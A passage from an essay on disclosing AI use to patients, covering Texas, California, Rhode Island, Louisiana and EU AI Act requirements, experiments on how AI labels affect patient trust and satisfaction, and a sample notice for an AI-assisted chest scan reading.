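A hospital that applies this framework has a conflict of interest, because it is rating the risk of a tool it bought. It also controls what patients can do with the information. If it offers no way to have a scan read without AI, patients can't act on a notice, and the hospital can cite that as a reason not to send one. The hospital should decide whether to offer an alternative before it decides whether patients could use the information.

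Patients can also come to ignore routine notices. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* points out that patients already face long standard forms about billing, security and state-mandated disclosures. They rarely read or understand these forms, and they must accept them or go without care at that clinic. Adding the line "we may use AI in your care" would probably protect the clinic more than it informed anyone. This objection is strong against a general notice at registration, but weaker against two sentences about one scan, sent with the result, because the patient is already reading about that scan.

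### What the laws require

Texas's unusually broad disclosure law, *S.B. No. 1188*, has required practitioners since 1 September 2025 to tell patients if they use AI for diagnostic purposes. The law covers AI that recommends a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's medical record, so it would apply if the doctor used the sepsis program. It sets no deadline for disclosure, prescribes no wording and makes no exceptions. The civil penalty can be up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing one.

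A second Texas law, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026 and is more detailed but harder to interpret. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the part of the state code that contains it, requires a disclosure if a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment". The patient must receive the disclosure by the date the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. It must be conspicuous and in plain language, but the provider may supply it through a link to a separate web page.

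The disclosure must tell the patient that he "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system". This wording suits a chatbot, but the man on the ward never interacts with the sepsis program. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as covering care in which the patient interacts with AI. That reading fits the required wording, but the statute's trigger for disclosure is much broader. Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149, and a provider has 60 days to fix a violation first.

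California regulates messages to patients more closely than it regulates diagnosis. AB 3030, which took effect in 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. It requires a disclaimer that AI generated the communication and clear instructions for reaching a human (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout a chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills need no disclaimer.

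AB 3030 also doesn't require disclosure for messages that a licensed provider has "read and reviewed", so patients may never learn that AI drafted them. This exemption gives clinics a reason to have a professional look at every message, which could prevent harm. But the law doesn't define a review, so a two-second glance might count, and the experiments with clinicians show that even careful reviewers miss errors.

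The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) confirms that the state's general law on medical practice requires no specific notice to patients about AI. Another law, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*. It requires facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when they use decision-support systems.

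Article 26(11) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to inform people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to have the deployer explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision if it significantly affects them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Both articles cover only the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. A hospital using the sepsis program, or software that reads scans, would therefore usually have no duty to patients under either article. The EU has also postponed Article 26(11) to December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system in those sections, so it will probably have little effect before then.

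The newer American state laws mostly concern recording and therapy:

- Rhode Island has required notice since June 2026 when providers use AI to document a visit. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) quotes its stated purpose as ensuring that patients are "properly notified" of providers' use of AI. But the duty doesn't extend to AI that reads scans or supports decisions, as Mondaq's *Rhode Island Becomes First State To Require AI Scribe Disclosure* (2026) explains, and the law specifies no wording or penalties.
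- Louisiana has required clinicians since 1 August 2026 to tell patients before an appointment if AI will transcribe it, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026). The notice must be spoken, AGG's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* adds. The original bill, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026), would have required the patient's consent and offered an opt-out.
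- Maine and Colorado have required consent since the summer of 2026 before therapists use AI to record or transcribe a session, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). Rhode Island has a narrower consent rule for therapy.

Colorado also rewrote its general AI law in May 2026, before the original took effect. Manatt Health reports that the new version exempts most care by providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Where notice is still required, a prominent posting on a public website is generally enough.

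| Law | What triggers it | When the patient hears | What the patient hears | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Texas SB 1188** | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | No set time | That the practitioner uses AI | None stated |
| **Texas HB 149** | AI used in relation to care | By the first date of service | That they are interacting with AI | Later notice allowed in emergencies |
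| **California AB 3030** | Generative AI writes or speaks to patients about their health | During each communication | That AI generated it, and how to reach a human | No notice if a licensed provider reviewed it |
| **EU AI Act, Article 26(11)** (from December 2027) | A listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision about someone | No set time | That they are subject to the system | Most medical devices are not listed |
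| **EU AI Act, Article 86** | A significant decision based on a listed system | When they ask | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Same list, with a few exclusions |
| **Rhode Island** | AI documents a visit | No detailed timing rule | That the provider uses AI for this | Diagnosis and decision support |
| **Louisiana** | AI transcribes a visit | Before the appointment | That AI will transcribe it | Other uses of AI |

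The man with the new hip would therefore have very different rights in different states. In Texas, his doctor would have to tell him that she had used AI, though perhaps not until the emergency was over. In California, the hospital wouldn't have to tell him, because the program isn't used to write messages to him. In Rhode Island, he might learn that AI had written the notes on his visit but not that it had suggested his diagnosis.

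The recording laws make some sense under the Stanford framework. A patient who hears about a recording can object before it starts, and he knows better than anyone what he said. But leaving out diagnosis is hard to defend if a tool's potential for harm also counts.

### What patients say they want

Surveys find broad support for disclosure but also considerable suspicion of AI in health care. In the surveys Mello and colleagues cite, only a third of Americans trusted health systems to use AI responsibly, and 70% to 80% had low expectations that AI would improve important aspects of their care.

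In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 524 American adults said which approach to a complex diagnosis they would trust most. Of these, 62.8% chose a physician relying only on their own expertise, and 26.7% chose a physician who diagnosed first and then consulted AI. Only 7.8% chose to have AI diagnose first and a physician check it. More than four in five worried that future physicians would rely on AI too much.

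These answers show what people find reassuring, but not which approach is safest. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, did far better with AI than without it. Someone who chooses the unaided physician in a survey may be imagining an excellent one with plenty of time.

People who discuss AI at more length can sound much calmer about it. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, focus-group participants generally said they wouldn't think differently of their doctor for using AI. Many thought it would show that the doctor was keeping up with new technology. Several based their trust on years with the same doctor, a history that survey respondents don't have when they judge a hypothetical physician.

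### What people do with a label

Experiments can measure how people react without asking them to predict it. In late 2023, Cavalier and colleagues sent hypothetical messages to members of a volunteer patient panel at Duke University's health system, and 1,455 people responded. The messages were about a prescription refill, a side effect, or a scan that might show cancer. Each came with a reply written by either physicians or GPT-3.5, an early language model. Cavalier's team randomly labeled the replies as written by AI or by a human, or left them unlabeled, so some respondents read a human's reply labeled as AI and others read an AI reply labeled as human.

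Respondents preferred replies written by AI, but rated replies lower when they were labeled as AI. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for AI-written replies than for human ones (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37), and ratings of feeling cared for were 0.43 points higher. A given reply scored 0.13 points lower with an AI label than with a human one (0.05 to 0.22), and 0.09 points lower than with no label (0.01 to 0.17).

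Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction only slightly. About 78% of people were satisfied when the label named AI, compared with 82% when it named a human and 81% when there was no label. The study found no sign that the effects of authorship and labelling interacted, so they can be added. With honest labels on both, an AI-written reply would score about 0.17 points higher than a human-written one (0.30 − 0.13). For these messages, a clinic could disclose its use of AI and still have more satisfied patients than if its doctors wrote every reply.

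That conclusion is limited because the AI's replies were longer and more detailed. Physicians had also checked them for accuracy, so the study doesn't show how people react to a wrong one. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients don't experience automation bias, but they measured satisfaction, and someone can dislike an AI label and still follow bad advice. The respondents were also older and more educated than the panel members who didn't respond.

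The AI label seemed to bother people about equally whether the message concerned a refill or a possible cancer, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference. This finding slightly weakens the case for telling patients only about high-risk uses.

A larger study, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), found a similar penalty for medical advice. Its 2,280 participants received identical advice under different labels. When the advice was labeled "AI" or "human + AI", they rated it as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

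### Trust in a doctor who uses AI

The same three researchers then showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors and asked them to rate the doctors (*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Some advertisements didn't mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table gives the average ratings out of 5.

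| | AI not mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating. The largest effects were on willingness to book an appointment, which fell by 0.40 standard deviations when the advertisement mentioned AI for diagnosis. At that size, a person who saw the plain advertisement would be keener to book than a person who saw the AI one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if mentioning AI made no difference.

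The differences between the three uses were too small to separate from chance. Even using AI for paperwork made a doctor seem less empathetic, although it might give her more time with patients. People may have been reacting mostly to the mention of AI rather than to how the doctor used it.

A newer experiment found the same pattern with a sharper contrast. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 American adults advertisements for doctors who either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or "never" used it. People rated the doctors who used AI as less competent and less warm. They were less willing to book an appointment with these doctors or follow their treatment plans, and more likely to want a second opinion.

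AI use explained about 7% of the variation in willingness to book and to follow the plan, and about 5% of the variation in perceived competence. For booking, that is a gap of roughly half a standard deviation, somewhat larger than in the earlier experiment. The gap may be larger because the comparison doctor advertised that she never uses AI, which could raise her own ratings as well as lower the other doctor's. The earlier experiment is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to add a notice, because its comparison group was told nothing about AI.

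The penalty was larger among people under 45. Reis and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation, but it gives hospitals little reason to expect distrust to fade as younger patients replace older ones. The doctor's own age, sex and race made no reliable difference to the overall penalty.

### Wanting to know and trusting less

People ask for disclosure and then think less of the doctor who provides it. These reactions are compatible, because people often want to know about things they dislike. A diner may reasonably ask whether a soup contains shellfish and send it back on learning that it does. It would be harder to argue that AI use was material if it made no difference to anyone's opinion.

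The loss of trust also depends on what people assumed beforehand. Cavalier's respondents gave similar ratings to replies labelled as human and replies with no label, which suggests that they assumed a human wrote the unlabelled ones. If so, a clinic that leaves the label off AI replies to keep its patients a little happier is relying on their mistaken belief that a person wrote them.

The advertisements probably exaggerate how much mentioning AI would affect an existing relationship between doctor and patient. Someone looking at a stranger's photograph and a line about AI has little other information about the doctor. Reis and his colleagues suggest that people read the line as a sign that the doctor is outsourcing her judgment. The focus-group participants were thinking about doctors they knew, who had already given them evidence of good judgment. But people are poor at predicting their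 own reactions, and the focus groups did not include an experiment in which patients were randomly assigned to hear that their own doctors used AI.

A bare "AI" label can still do harm, because it doesn't help patients or doctors tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose a program's recommendations are right 90% of the time, doctors pass on all of them, and the label leads 3% of patients to refuse treatment. Of 1,000 patients, 27 would refuse treatment they needed and only three would avoid a mistake. Patients are entitled to refuse for any reason, but a notice that also explains who examined them and offers a way to check the recommendation would give them a better basis for deciding.

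### UC San Diego's label

UC San Diego Health began testing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in 2023 and chose to label them. Patients see a note that part of the message was generated automatically and that a named clinician has reviewed and edited it. AB 3030 wouldn't require this note, because the law exempts reviewed messages.

The label is informative because it describes what both the software and the clinician did. It is also usually accurate. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. But software that adds "reviewed and edited" automatically will add it even when a doctor sends a draft unchanged. A hospital could avoid this by having the software check whether the text had changed and choose between "reviewed" and "reviewed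 and edited", but the software still couldn't detect whether the doctor had read the draft properly.

Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their respondents to rank five possible labels. The most popular, which 33% put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Random choices would have given each label about 20%, so respondents showed some preference but were far from agreeing. Hospitals should be wary of this wording, because it would be false if a language model wrote the whole draft and the doctor changed one word. The researchers had drafted all five labels partly to make patients comfortable, and they didn't test whether readers understood what the AI had done.

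### A notice for an AI-read scan

Suppose a hospital uses an AI program to mark possible tumors on chest scans. A radiologist examines the images, looks at the program's marks and writes the report. The hospital could send this invented notice with the result:

> We used an artificial intelligence (AI) program to help read your chest scan. The program marks spots that could be cancer. Dr. Maria Lopez, a radiologist, examined all the images, looked at the program's marks and wrote your report. You can ask for another radiologist to read your scan without the program by replying to this message or calling 555-0142. There is no charge, and asking will not delay your treatment.

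The notice uses the words "artificial intelligence" because some patients won't realize that "automated tools" includes AI. Evidence from Duke suggests that this will lower patients' satisfaction slightly, by perhaps a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. That figure comes from messages and may not apply to scans.

The sentence about marking spots has less experimental support. Naming the AI's purpose made no clear difference to how people saw the doctors in the advertisements, so the hospital shouldn't expect the sentence to restore trust. The reason to include it is accuracy, since a patient might otherwise think that the program had made the diagnosis or had only filed the images.

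Many patients want a physician in charge, so they will probably welcome the radiologist's name. But advice labelled "human + AI" still scored below advice labelled "human", so naming her may not remove the penalty for using AI. The notice describes what Dr. Lopez did and doesn't promise that the result is correct. Clinicians sometimes accept a program's mistakes, so "a doctor has verified this result" would claim too much. If the hospital's practice differs, for example if she looks only at the images the program marks, the notice must say so.

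Offering another reading lets the patient act on the information, which matters under the Stanford framework, and it goes further than the contact instructions in AB 3030. The second radiologist shouldn't see the program's marks or the first report, because either could lead her to the same mistake. None of these experiments tested such an offer, so nobody knows how many patients would accept. If the hospital reads 2,000 scans a month, 1% of patients ask, and each new reading takes 15 minutes, the offer will take five hours of a radiologist's time a month. If the hospital can't spare the time, it should leave the offer out, because giving patients a phone number that doesn't get them another reading is worse than giving them no number.

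The notice gives no accuracy figure. A patient could reasonably want one, but a figure such as "95% accurate" can mislead. If ten of every 1,000 people scanned have cancer, a program that marked nobody would be right 99% of the time. It would be more useful to report how many cancers the radiologist and program together miss and how many healthy people they call back. The hospital could put those numbers on a linked page and test whether patients understand them before adding them to the notice.

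This notice comes too late for HB 149, which requires disclosure by the date of the scan. A Texas hospital would also need a line at check-in, such as "Our radiologists use an AI program to help read chest scans. Please ask if you would prefer a reading without it." The patient could then choose before the AI is involved. Someone who arrives unconscious could get the same information once he is well enough to read it. A cautious Texas lawyer might also want the statutory sentence about "interacting" with an AI system, though for a scan it would probably confuse more people than it helped.

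Before adopting the notice, the hospital could randomly send some patients this version and others a single line saying that AI was used. It could then ask patients if they know who made their diagnosis and what they can do if they have doubts, and count how many request another reading and how many miss a follow-up appointment. These measures would compare the notices better than a satisfaction score. If the longer notice left patients better informed but led more of them to skip follow-up care, the hospital would need to rewrite it, perhaps by putting the result and the next appointment first.
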